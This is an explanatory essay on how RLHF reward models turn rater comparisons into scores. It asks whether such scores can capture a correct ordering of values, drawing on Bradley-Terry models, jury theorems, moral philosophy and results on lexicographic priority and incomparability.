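# Whether learned preference and reward rankings can represent a correct ordering of values

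## How reward models rank responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, with a higher number meaning a better response. The numbers can therefore be used to rank responses. Companies that build AI systems train reward models on human judgements, then use the numbers to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The people who supply the judgements weigh such things as honesty, kindness and the avoidance of harm, so the ranking of responses could also be read as a ranking of values, which may or may not be correct.

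Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began with simulated robots and Atari games, moved to text around 2019, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In the basic recipe, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Developers now run this recipe as one part of a longer process, post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Those problems don't need a learned ranking, so reward models are used for the rest, which Lambert describes as style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM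 Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) covers a variant in which an AI model supplies the judgements instead of people. This costs far less but introduces other biases, such as the AI model's preference for its own writing.

### One comparison, from rater to score

Suppose a user pastes in a short story and asks whether to send it to a magazine. The language model produces two responses. Response A says the ending does not work and suggests a fix. Response B praises the story throughout. A rater, typically a paid contractor with written guidelines, picks A. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up one comparison.

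Real projects collect several comparisons at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, raters picked the best of four responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking served as a comparison, so ranking nine responses produced 36 comparisons.

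The guidelines given to labelers shape the order a reward model learns. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data. In their final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. Their reward model therefore learned an order that they knew differed, on some pairs, from the one they wanted.

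The data used to train reward models usually doesn't show whether a rater thought response A was far better than B or only barely better. According to Lambert, most developers discard any rating of preference strength and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used preference strength in training its Llama 2 models, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Say that early in training this number is 0.2 for response A and 1.3 for response B, so that the reward model has the pair the wrong way round. To correct it, training needs a rule that connects two scores with a rater's choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar as a way of rating sports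 teams from the results of their matches. Writing r(A) for the score of A, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75 percent (odds of three to one), and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90 percent (nine to one).

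Training then minimises a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

With the early scores, the gap is −1.1, the formula gives A only a 25 percent chance, and the loss is 1.39. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise r(A) and lower r(B), making the largest adjustments for the pairs that the scores get most wrong. After many thousands of such steps over the whole dataset, the scores might be 2.0 for A and 0.9 for B. The gap is now 1.1, the probability 75 percent and the loss 0.29. A wider gap would lower the loss on this pair further, but other raters picked the flattering response in similar pairs, which limits the gap.

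Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give the standard reading of the 75 percent in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. On this reading, each response has one true score, every rater adds a personal bias to it, and a randomly drawn rater has a 75 percent chance of picking A. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. A fitted score therefore looks the same whether a quarter of raters firmly prefer B or every rater picks B a quarter of the time.

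Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the predicted preference. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 have the same gap as 2.0 and 0.9, so both pairs give a 75 percent chance that the first response is preferred. Zero is therefore not a neutral point, and a negative score does not mean a bad response. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the responses written by their contractors averaged zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy to train from them.

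In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. The reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by a held-out group of raters. That accuracy is respectable, since it is close to how well one rater predicts another, but it measures only agreement with raters.

A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that responses share, and almost every pair it orders is one that no rater has seen. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard that had ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons.

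### From scores to a trained policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling: generate sixteen responses, say, score them all and keep the top one. RLHF goes further and changes the language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty pulls the other way:

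maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Pan and colleagues explain the first problem by noting that the policy drifts during training towards responses increasingly unlike any in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

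The exact solution to this penalised problem is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and A scores 1.1 higher than B. If β is 1, the policy produces A about three times as often as B. If β is 0.5, it produces A about nine times as often. The policy therefore still produces the lower-ranked response, at a rate that depends on the size of the score gap as well as its direction.

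Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same comparisons but dispenses with the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution, which gives the best policy for a set of scores, to recover the scores from the policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. The constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only differences between scores, so DPO can use this log-ratio in the loss in place of a score and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) accordingly classes the result as an implicit reward model. However, the implicit score measures change from the starting model. If that model was ten times as likely to produce B as A, and training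 triples the relative odds of A, the implicit score ranks A higher even though the policy is still more than three times as likely to produce B. Researchers therefore separately measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other.

*RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which output a score, and generative ones, which write their verdict as text, often after some reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent findings that a correct preference can come with an unreliable rationale. It also notes that most conventional reward models still predict a score or a preference directly. The question of a correct ordering applies most directly to models that output scores.

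### Kinds of ordering

A third response to the story prompt, C, declines to give an opinion. In this example, the reward model's scores are 2.0 for A, 0.9 for B and −1.3 for C.

An ordering is *complete* if, for every pair of items, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal. The scores do this for all three pairs, but a rater's ordering may be incomplete. For example, a rater might put both A and B above C but be unable to weigh the honesty of one against the warmth of the other.

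An ordering is *transitive* if, whenever it places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. A rater could prefer A to B because A is more candid, B to C because B is warmer, and C to A because C's silence does less harm to a beginner's confidence. Each choice makes sense on its own, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three responses can match all three choices.

A reward model that gives each response a single score always produces a complete and transitive order, even if the judgements it was trained on were neither. Of any two scores, one is higher or they are equal, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A generative model that compares two responses at a time and picks a winner may not produce such an order. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as a human rater can.

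A ranking is *ordinal* if only the order of its scores is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the distances between them are meaningful too. Scores of 2.0, 0.9 and −1.3 for A, B and C give the same ordinal ranking as scores of 3, 2 and 1, but a different cardinal one. In the first set, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 75 percent probability that A is preferred to B and a 90 percent probability that B is preferred to C. In the second set, the gaps are equal, so both probabilities are 73 percent.

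Whether a reward model must get only the order of responses right, or also the gaps between their scores, depends on how it is used. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order, because changing the gaps without changing the order leaves the same response on top. Sun and colleagues argue on this basis for aiming at order-consistency, which means that the model's scores put every pair of responses in the same order as the true scores. Training with the KL penalty also requires accurate gaps, because they determine how often the policy gives each response.

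### What the scores are scores of

The pipeline scores only responses to prompts, not outcomes, such as the writer giving up or selling the story, or values, such as honesty or kindness. Anyone who wants a ranking of outcomes or values has to infer it from the scores of responses and decide how to do so.

Pairs of responses that set two values against each other can provide evidence of how a reward model ranks those values. Response A scores 1.1 higher than response B, which may mean that the model ranks honesty above kindness. The gap could also reflect length or specificity, since A is probably longer and more specific than B, and Lambert lists length bias among the known problems with RLHF. Much confidence in the first explanation would require many pairs that keep the same conflict between values but vary everything else.

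In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token (a word or fragment of a word) in each model's vocabulary as a response, then sorted the tokens by score. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The resulting lists include an explicit ranking of words that name values. For one small Gemma-based model, the list begins with "LOVE" at 4.562, "felicity" at 4.469 and "love" at 4.344. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between "LOVE" and "love" amounts to a 55 percent preference for the capitalized form. Both forms name the same value, so the ranking partly reflects wording.

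The free constant is a further obstacle because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Their choices determine the score differences within each prompt, but not how scores for different prompts compare. If an honest reply about the story scores 2.0 and a gentle reply to a bereaved user scores 1.0, we can't infer how honesty ranks against gentleness. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argue that comparing across prompts would tend to improve the data, but same-prompt comparison remains common practice.

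Even a reward model free of these faults would reproduce its raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Such a group's preferences might or might not match a correct ordering of values.

Suppose that, under some stated account of what makes an ordering correct, the correct ordering places response A above response B for a prompt x. The learned ordering agrees on that pair if the reward model gives A the higher score, so that r(x, A) > r(x, B). It is hard to tell which pairs, if any, the two orderings agree on, because reward models are usually checked against another set of human choices, and those may also differ from the correct ordering.

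## What would make an ordering of values correct

Whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly depends on what makes a ranking correct. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended four main standards: a person's actual preferences, the preferences that person would have if informed and reflective, norms that people with different values could agree on, and an order that is correct regardless of what anyone thinks. Some philosophers deny that an order of this last kind exists. The four standards agree on many pairs of responses. For example, they all rank sound advice about treating a burn above unsound advice. They can disagree when two values conflict.

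One such conflict troubled the theologian Augustine, in *Against Lying*, about 1,600 years ago. A man is gravely ill, and his only son has died. The father asks a visitor whether his son is alive, and learning of the death could kill him. Augustine argues that if the visitor stays silent or answers evasively, the father will notice the visitor's fear and conclude that his son is dead. "I don't know" would be as much a lie as "he is alive". So the visitor must either tell the truth or lie.

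The same choice could come up as a comparison for a reward model. Suppose the man puts his question to a hospital's AI assistant, which has access to the record of the son's death. A rater then chooses between a response that gently tells him his son has died and one that tells him his son is well.

### Actual preferences

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same habit in AI research, in the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Preferences are attractive because researchers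 can collect them without telling people what they ought to want.

Suppose a patient told his sister last week that he wanted no bad news until he recovered. By that preference, a comforting lie ranks above the truth. But he has now asked a direct question, which suggests he wants to know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The man might choose to hear the truth and still like the lie better, so even his actual preferences may not give a single order.

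One argument against equating preferences with values is that a preference records that one option beats another but not why. People construct their preferences out of what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty and kindness, which both describe and evaluate an act. Two raters may both prefer lying to a sick man over telling him bad news, one because the truth might kill him and the other because bad news is unpleasant to deliver. If a healthy man asks the same question, the first rater will prefer the truth, while the second will still prefer the lie. Their recorded preferences about the sick man were identical, so that record doesn't determine how to rank the answers to the healthy man.

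The most serious objection to using actual preferences as the standard is that they can be bad. People want things that harm them or wrong others. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people also adapt their wants to what is available. On their view, someone who has lived under oppression for years may have stopped wanting freedom. Defenders of the standard can rightly answer that overruling people's preferences for their own good is also dangerous. That is a reason to act cautiously, but it doesn't make the preferences correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a reasonable guide in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

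### Informed and reflective preferences

A natural answer is that the correct ordering is the one a person would prefer if they knew the facts and had thought them through. In the 1950s, Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed theories in which the reactions of an ideally informed observer determine what is right. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and reflected better.

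In the sickroom case, the informed version of the man already knows that his son is dead, so applying this standard means asking what he would want someone to tell his uninformed self. He might want the truth, so that he could arrange the funeral and change a will that leaves everything to his son. If he also knew that the shock would kill him within the hour, he might want the lie. Under this standard, his remark to his sister counts only if he would stand by it with full knowledge.

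It is hard to define good reflection without already assuming what makes an ordering of values correct. The man might reflect well when he is calm, or when grief has made his loss vivid to him. If the choice between these conditions is a preference, the standard depends on a further preference that nobody has examined. If something other than preference settles the choice, then preferences are not what makes an ordering correct.

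Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people can also change their minds without learning anything. Suppose the man had joined a religious community some years earlier and come to regard every lie as a sin. He had the same information before and after, so we cannot use better information to decide between his earlier willingness to accept the lie and his later refusal.

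### Norms that people could agree on

Contractualists look for terms that people could accept from one another. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a principle is right if nobody could reasonably reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that the people a system affects should negotiate the standards it follows, and that these standards should suit its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes respecting users' values, not manipulating users, and leaving hard choices to them.

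On this view, raters' judgments are evidence about a standard but do not set it. The InstructGPT raters, for example, judged how helpful, truthful and harmless a response was, rather than whether they would have wanted it for themselves.

People who disagree about mercy and candour could probably still agree on a norm for hospital assistants. A woman who would lie to her own dying father may still want the assistant to tell her only the truth, because if it is allowed to lie to spare patients, they have no reason to feel reassured when it says "your son is well". Under a norm against such lies, the truth ranks above the lie. But the norm applies to the assistant's role, and the same people might leave a patient's sister free to lie to him. The correct order of the same two sentences would then depend on whether the assistant or the sister was speaking.

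Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the concern that people may never agree. A system could follow the norms that people would agree on if they bargained, even if they never do. People who disagree can each run their own system when it has little effect on anyone else. Agreeing on norms is also probably far easier than agreeing on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

The last reply seems right, but it doesn't provide a full ranking, since a handful of agreed norms leaves most pairs of responses unordered. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker. What people would agree on depends on how informed and fair-minded we imagine them to be, so we again have to choose ideal conditions. Critics of Scanlon add that if people have good reasons to reject a principle, those reasons already make it wrong, and the agreement isn't needed to explain why.

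### An order that holds whatever anyone thinks

For Augustine, an ordering of values is correct if it matches the order God fixed, and human agreement cannot change that order. In *City of God*, he defines virtue as "the order of love". All created things are good, but some are better than others, and people do wrong when they love a lesser good more than a greater one. If a miser prefers gold to justice, the fault lies in the miser, not the gold. In *De doctrina christiana*, he puts God above every human being and another human being above one's own body. He also lists ways of getting the order wrong. A person can love more what deserves less love, love two things equally that deserve different degrees of love, or love two things unequally that deserve the same. A learned ranking can make the same mistakes when it compares two options, by reversing their order, ranking them equal when one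 is better, or ranking one higher when they are equal.

The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) ranked values from pleasure at the bottom through utility, vitality and culture to holiness at the top, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011). He thought people feel this order rather than reason their way to it, through the depth and duration of the fulfilment that higher values bring. He also saw the order in sacrifices, such as giving up pleasure for health. In his view, the values a thing carries can vary between cultures, so a cow has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher, but the holy always ranks above the vital.

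Augustine ranks the truth above the lie, although he admits that the objections move him "exceedingly". He argues by analogy that if a woman would die of passion unless a man slept with her, the man's chastity would not be murder, and neither is truthfulness when the truth kills. In the following chapter, reprinted in *Moral Treatises of St. Augustin*, he adds that whoever allows this lie will go on to allow slightly worse ones until there is nowhere left to resist. This prediction about human weakness supports a strict policy more than it supports the verdict on this lie. The analogy addresses that verdict more directly, but it will persuade only those who already think that a merciful lie is wrong in something like the way that unchastity was for Augustine.

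Scheler's ranks seem to favour the truth as well. The encyclopedia entry *Scheler, Max (1874–1928)*, which gives four ranks instead of five, places the true among the cultural values, above vital and sensory ones. But a follower of Scheler could defend the lie by arguing that it protects a man's life, and that he must be alive to pursue truth or holiness, so even a settled ranking of values does not by itself determine which of the two responses is better.

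More recent moral realists, including Derek Parfit, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch, have argued that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Realists need not accept ranks like Scheler's or agree about the sickroom case. A realist who is also a utilitarian, and so judges acts by their effects on well-being, would rank the lie first if it spared more suffering than it caused.

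The hardest question for all of them is how anyone could know the order. Augustine felt pity for the father and love of the truth, and he trusted the love of the truth, but someone who trusts the pity has an equally direct feeling to go on. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street gave the problem an evolutionary form. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people's ancestors reproduce, so if the true order of values is independent of those attitudes, a match between the two would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to discover mathematical truths that never helped anyone reproduce.

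### Error theorists and relativists

J. L. Mackie concluded in 1977 that there are no objective values. On his error theory, someone who calls the truth morally better than the lie is claiming an objective fact. Since there are no such facts, that claim is false, and so is the claim that the lie is better. His first main argument was that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by their varying success in perceiving one moral reality. His second was that objective values would be very strange, since recognising one would have to give a person a reason or motive to act. Realists answer the first argument by pointing out that people also disagree about history, and no one infers that nothing happened. They answer the second by saying that the norms of good reasoning would be just as strange, yet Mackie had to rely on them to argue at all.

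Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a moral framework. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and in motion relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether the passenger is really moving. In the same way, a lie may be wrong relative to one community's morality and permissible relative to another's. The drawback of this view is that people who rejected their own society's morality, as early abolitionists did, cannot have been right in any sense that their opponents were bound to accept.

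Error theorists and relativists can both still usefully ask whether a ranking is correct. An error theorist can check a reward model against the man's preferences or the hospital's norms, and a relativist can check it against the code of a named community. Both would deny only that some further fact makes one of these standards the right one.

The choice of standard still has practical consequences. Suppose a reward model scores the truth 1.1 above the lie. That ranking is correct by Augustine's order and by a hospital norm against lying, but wrong by the wish the man expressed to his sister, so no amount of extra training can make the model satisfy all three.

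### Why a good fit does not certify correctness

Whichever standard is the right one, there is a short argument that a close fit to human comparisons cannot certify that a reward model's ranking is correct:

1. At best, training makes the reward model reproduce the pattern of judgements in its data.
2. That pattern can depart from the correct ordering.
3. So a reward model can fit the judgements as well as possible and still have some pairs the wrong way round.

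The claim about training follows from the loss function. Suppose 30 percent of raters choose the truth in the sickroom, and let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. The average loss is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.3. The best-fitting scores therefore put the truth 0.85 below the lie, with an average loss of 0.61. If the truth is in fact the better response, a reward model with the opposite scores would have the pair right, but its loss would be 0.95, and training would push it back towards the wrong order.

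This is also the best case. With too little data, or with judgements that form cycles, the scores will not even match the pattern. A reward model might start out with better tendencies than its raters, since its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of human writing. But wherever those tendencies go against the ratings, the model will fit the ratings less well.

How far raters' judgements can depart from the correct ordering depends on the standard of correctness. If raters judged answers to their own questions, and the standard was their actual preferences, their errors would come mostly from haste and slips. In practice, contractors judge on behalf of strangers. The wording of the question also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most users saying yes. These answers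 show fairly well what users would enjoy, but they are a poor guide to what users think is right all things considered, which might give weight to authors' rights. Judgements can depart further from the correct ordering if the standard is informed preferences, agreed norms or an objective order, because each of these allows for people's present judgements to be mistaken.

The argument is sound, I think it fair to say of any standard that leaves this room, but it proves something modest.

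It does not show that any particular ranking is wrong, or that a good fit cannot be strong evidence of correctness.

### Judgements as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat preferences as informative about the values behind them. If each judgement carries a little information about the correct order, many judgements together might carry a lot. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a result of this kind in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

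Take three judges who are each right 55 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.17, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. The majority is therefore right about 57 percent of the time. With 101 judges, at least 51 have to be right, and the probability of that is

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. This comes to about 84 percent. With 1,001 judges it is above 99.9 percent.

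Reward models are rarely trained on 101 ratings of the same pair, but training pools comparisons that pose similar conflicts, and the kind of response that most raters favour tends to score higher. Where raters split 55 to 45, the scores differ by only 0.2. If the raters are independent and each is slightly better than chance, the higher score could still be a very reliable sign of the better response.

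A majority vote is more reliable than a single rater only if raters are better than chance. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding raters makes it worse. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether raters are better or worse than chance. Suppose 56 of 101 raters pick the lie and 45 pick the truth, a margin of 11. Someone who starts with even odds and knows that raters are right 55 percent of the time should now put the odds at about nine to one that the lie is the better response, since (0.55/0.45)¹¹ is about 9. If raters are right 45 percent of the time, the same votes make it about nine to one that the truth is better. Someone who thinks the two levels of competence are equally likely learns nothing from the votes about which response is better. Evidence of competence has to come from elsewhere, such as pairs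 whose correct order is already known.

The theorem also requires that the judges' question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on their vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't require moral realism, since norms that a society constructed before the vote would be enough. The question must also be clear. In a presidential election, voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Raters who must pick the "better" reply to the sick man face a similar ambiguity, so two who disagree may both be right because they are answering different questions.

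### When judges share a bias

Raters usually work separately, but this doesn't make their judgements independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges who never influence one another can still err together, because they share evidence, concepts, methods or working conditions. Raters of the sickroom pair read the same guidelines and the same two pieces of text, and none of them sees the man find out a month later that the assistant lied to him. If not seeing this leads one rater to undervalue the truth, it probably leads others to do the same.

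Suppose shared circumstances help the raters on two-thirds of questions, where each is right 65 percent of the time, and mislead them on the other third, where each is right only 35 percent of the time. Their average is still 55 percent. But a majority of 101 now gets nearly all of the helpful questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 67 percent of the time instead of 84 percent. A million raters would do no better. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013. It assumes that, at every degree of strength, circumstances help the judges at least as often as they mislead them. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the share of questions on which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer.

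Pooling judgements lowers accuracy on the misleading questions. A single rater gets 35 percent of them right, and a majority vote of 101 raters gets almost none right. A reward model trained on enough of these judgements would rank most of these pairs backwards, and its fit would not reveal the error. Raters split 65 to 35 on both kinds of question, so rater agreement, the model's loss and its accuracy on new raters from the same pool would all look the same for the pairs it ranked correctly and the pairs it ranked backwards.

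Raters whose errors have different sources could help where more raters of the same kind cannot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking the people a harm would affect most to judge it, partly because they tend to know more about it. In the sickroom case, these might be patients and bereaved parents, some of whom have learned that someone lied to them for their own good. They could bring their own biases, and to find out whether they judged better than the contractors, a developer would again need some pairs whose correct order did not depend on either group's votes.

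## Whether a single score can express such an ordering

Even if a developer knew the correct order of every pair of responses, a reward model would still have to express that order with one number per response. This is easy for a complete and transitive ordering of a finite list, because the items can be numbered from worst to best. It is harder, and sometimes impossible, if the ordering covers outcomes that vary continuously, leaves some pairs unranked, or contains a cycle.

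### Weight and strict priority

"Honesty ranks above convenience" could mean that honesty has greater weight, so that a little of it is worth a lot of convenience. It could also mean that honesty has strict priority, so that no amount of convenience makes up for any loss of honesty. Augustine gave truthfulness strict priority and would not allow a lie even to save a life. The philosopher James Griffin calls strict priority "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

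Suppose an AI assistant fills in a long insurance form. Let n be the number of questions it answers truthfully and c the number of minutes it saves the user. With weights of 100 and 1,

score = 100n + c

Suppose a score counts one truthful answer as much as 100 minutes saved. By this score, the assistant should give a false answer whenever that saves 101 minutes. Raising the weight on honesty to a million minutes only raises the threshold to about two years. If the convenience that a false answer could provide has no limit, no finite weight gives honesty strict priority.

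A different formula does give strict priority:

score = n + c/(1 + c)

If c is the number of minutes saved, the fraction c/(1 + c) rises with every minute but never reaches 1. It is 0.5 for one minute, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine. An extra truthful answer adds a full point, so it always outweighs any amount of time saved. If two forms have the same number of truthful answers, the one that saves more time scores higher.

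This works because truthful answers come in whole units. Suppose instead that honesty is a matter of degree, such as how accurate an impression the form gives, and that its level h can be any real number. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score respects strict priority between two continuous quantities. The proof is short:

1. At each level of honesty, a form that saves one minute must score higher than a form that saves none. The two scores have a gap between them.
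2. The gaps for different levels of honesty cannot overlap, because every score at a higher level must exceed every score at a lower one.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of honesty has a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but no list contains all the real numbers. There are therefore too few fractions to go round.

*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states Debreu's general condition for sets too large to list. A score exists if and only if some listable subset has a member strictly between any two ranked items outside it. If the set itself can be listed, a complete and transitive ordering always has a score. One can construct it by taking the items one at a time and giving each a number between those of its nearest neighbours so far, which is always possible because another number lies between any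 two.

Responses belong to this easier class because each is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so every response that a language model could ever produce can be listed. Debreu's theorem therefore does not rule out a reward model that ranks responses correctly, even if the correct ordering contains strict priorities. The theorem applies to the outcomes behind the responses, where quantities such as pain and time may vary continuously.

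Computers set a tighter limit because they store scores with finite precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, 1 + c/(1 + c) rounds to 2 once c passes 255. A form with one truthful answer that saves 300 minutes would tie with a form with two truthful answers that saves no time. Even an exact score gives only the right order, but the distances between scores also matter when a policy trains on them or when the options are gambles.

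Debreu's result does not apply to scores drawn from a larger number system than the reals. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the score h + εc gives honesty (h) strict priority over convenience (c) for all real values of h and c, because multiplying any amount of convenience by ε leaves it smaller than any real difference in honesty. A program could produce the same ordering by storing h and c as a pair and comparing c only when the values of h are equal.

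It's doubtful that a correct ordering would contain strict priority between continuous quantities. Convenience would count only between options exactly equal in honesty, and exact equality almost never occurs when honesty can take any value. An assistant would have to spend a year of the user's time to make the form a billionth more accurate. A more plausible relation is one that Griffin called discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another, although a small quantity of it does not. An ordinary score can express this even when both quantities are continuous:

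score = h + 10c/(1 + c)

The convenience term is always below 10, so an advantage of ten units of honesty outweighs any amount of time saved. But saving nine minutes counts as much as nine units of honesty, so it outweighs any honesty advantage of less than nine units.

### Incomparability and parity

Every pair discussed so far has had an order, but some pairs may not. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and there may be no truth about which was more creative overall. People usually assume that if two items are comparable at all, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis. Giving every item a score goes further and assumes that every pair is related in one of these ways.

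The small-improvement argument aims to show that some pairs do not. Take a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The accounting career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original accounting career.
3. The better-paid accounting career is still not better than the skydiving career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The better-paid accounting career would then be better than skydiving, which it is not.
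5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

A single score cannot express the ordering if neither accounting nor skydiving is the better career, and a better-paid accounting career is better than the original but not better than skydiving. If accounting and skydiving both score 5, the better-paid accounting career scores more than 5 and so ranks above skydiving. If they have different scores, one of them ranks above the other.

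Chang uses an example about taste to answer the objection that one career really is better and people don't know which. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup of tea, but she might still not prefer it to the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely here because she is the authority on how things taste to her.

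The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded from arguments of this kind that some options are incomparable. Chang thinks this conclusion is too strong, since two items may compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her argument starts with a sculptor so bad that he is plainly less creative than Mozart. She then imagines him improving in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If one small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

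That premise, the Difference Principle, is the weak point. Martijn Boot argues that it is mistaken and that the small-improvement argument supports Raz's conclusion instead. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) compares Chang's reasoning to the ancient paradox that a single grain must be a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Elson argues that if "comparable" is vague, her argument probably has the same flaw, and that if it is precise, the argument either assumes what it needs to prove or won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

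In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome rejects both incomparability and parity. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and the student would contribute a great deal, while staying is definitely better if the journey is very dangerous and likely to fail. For journeys in between, Broome holds that it is vague which is better, just as it is vague whether some shades of orange count as red.

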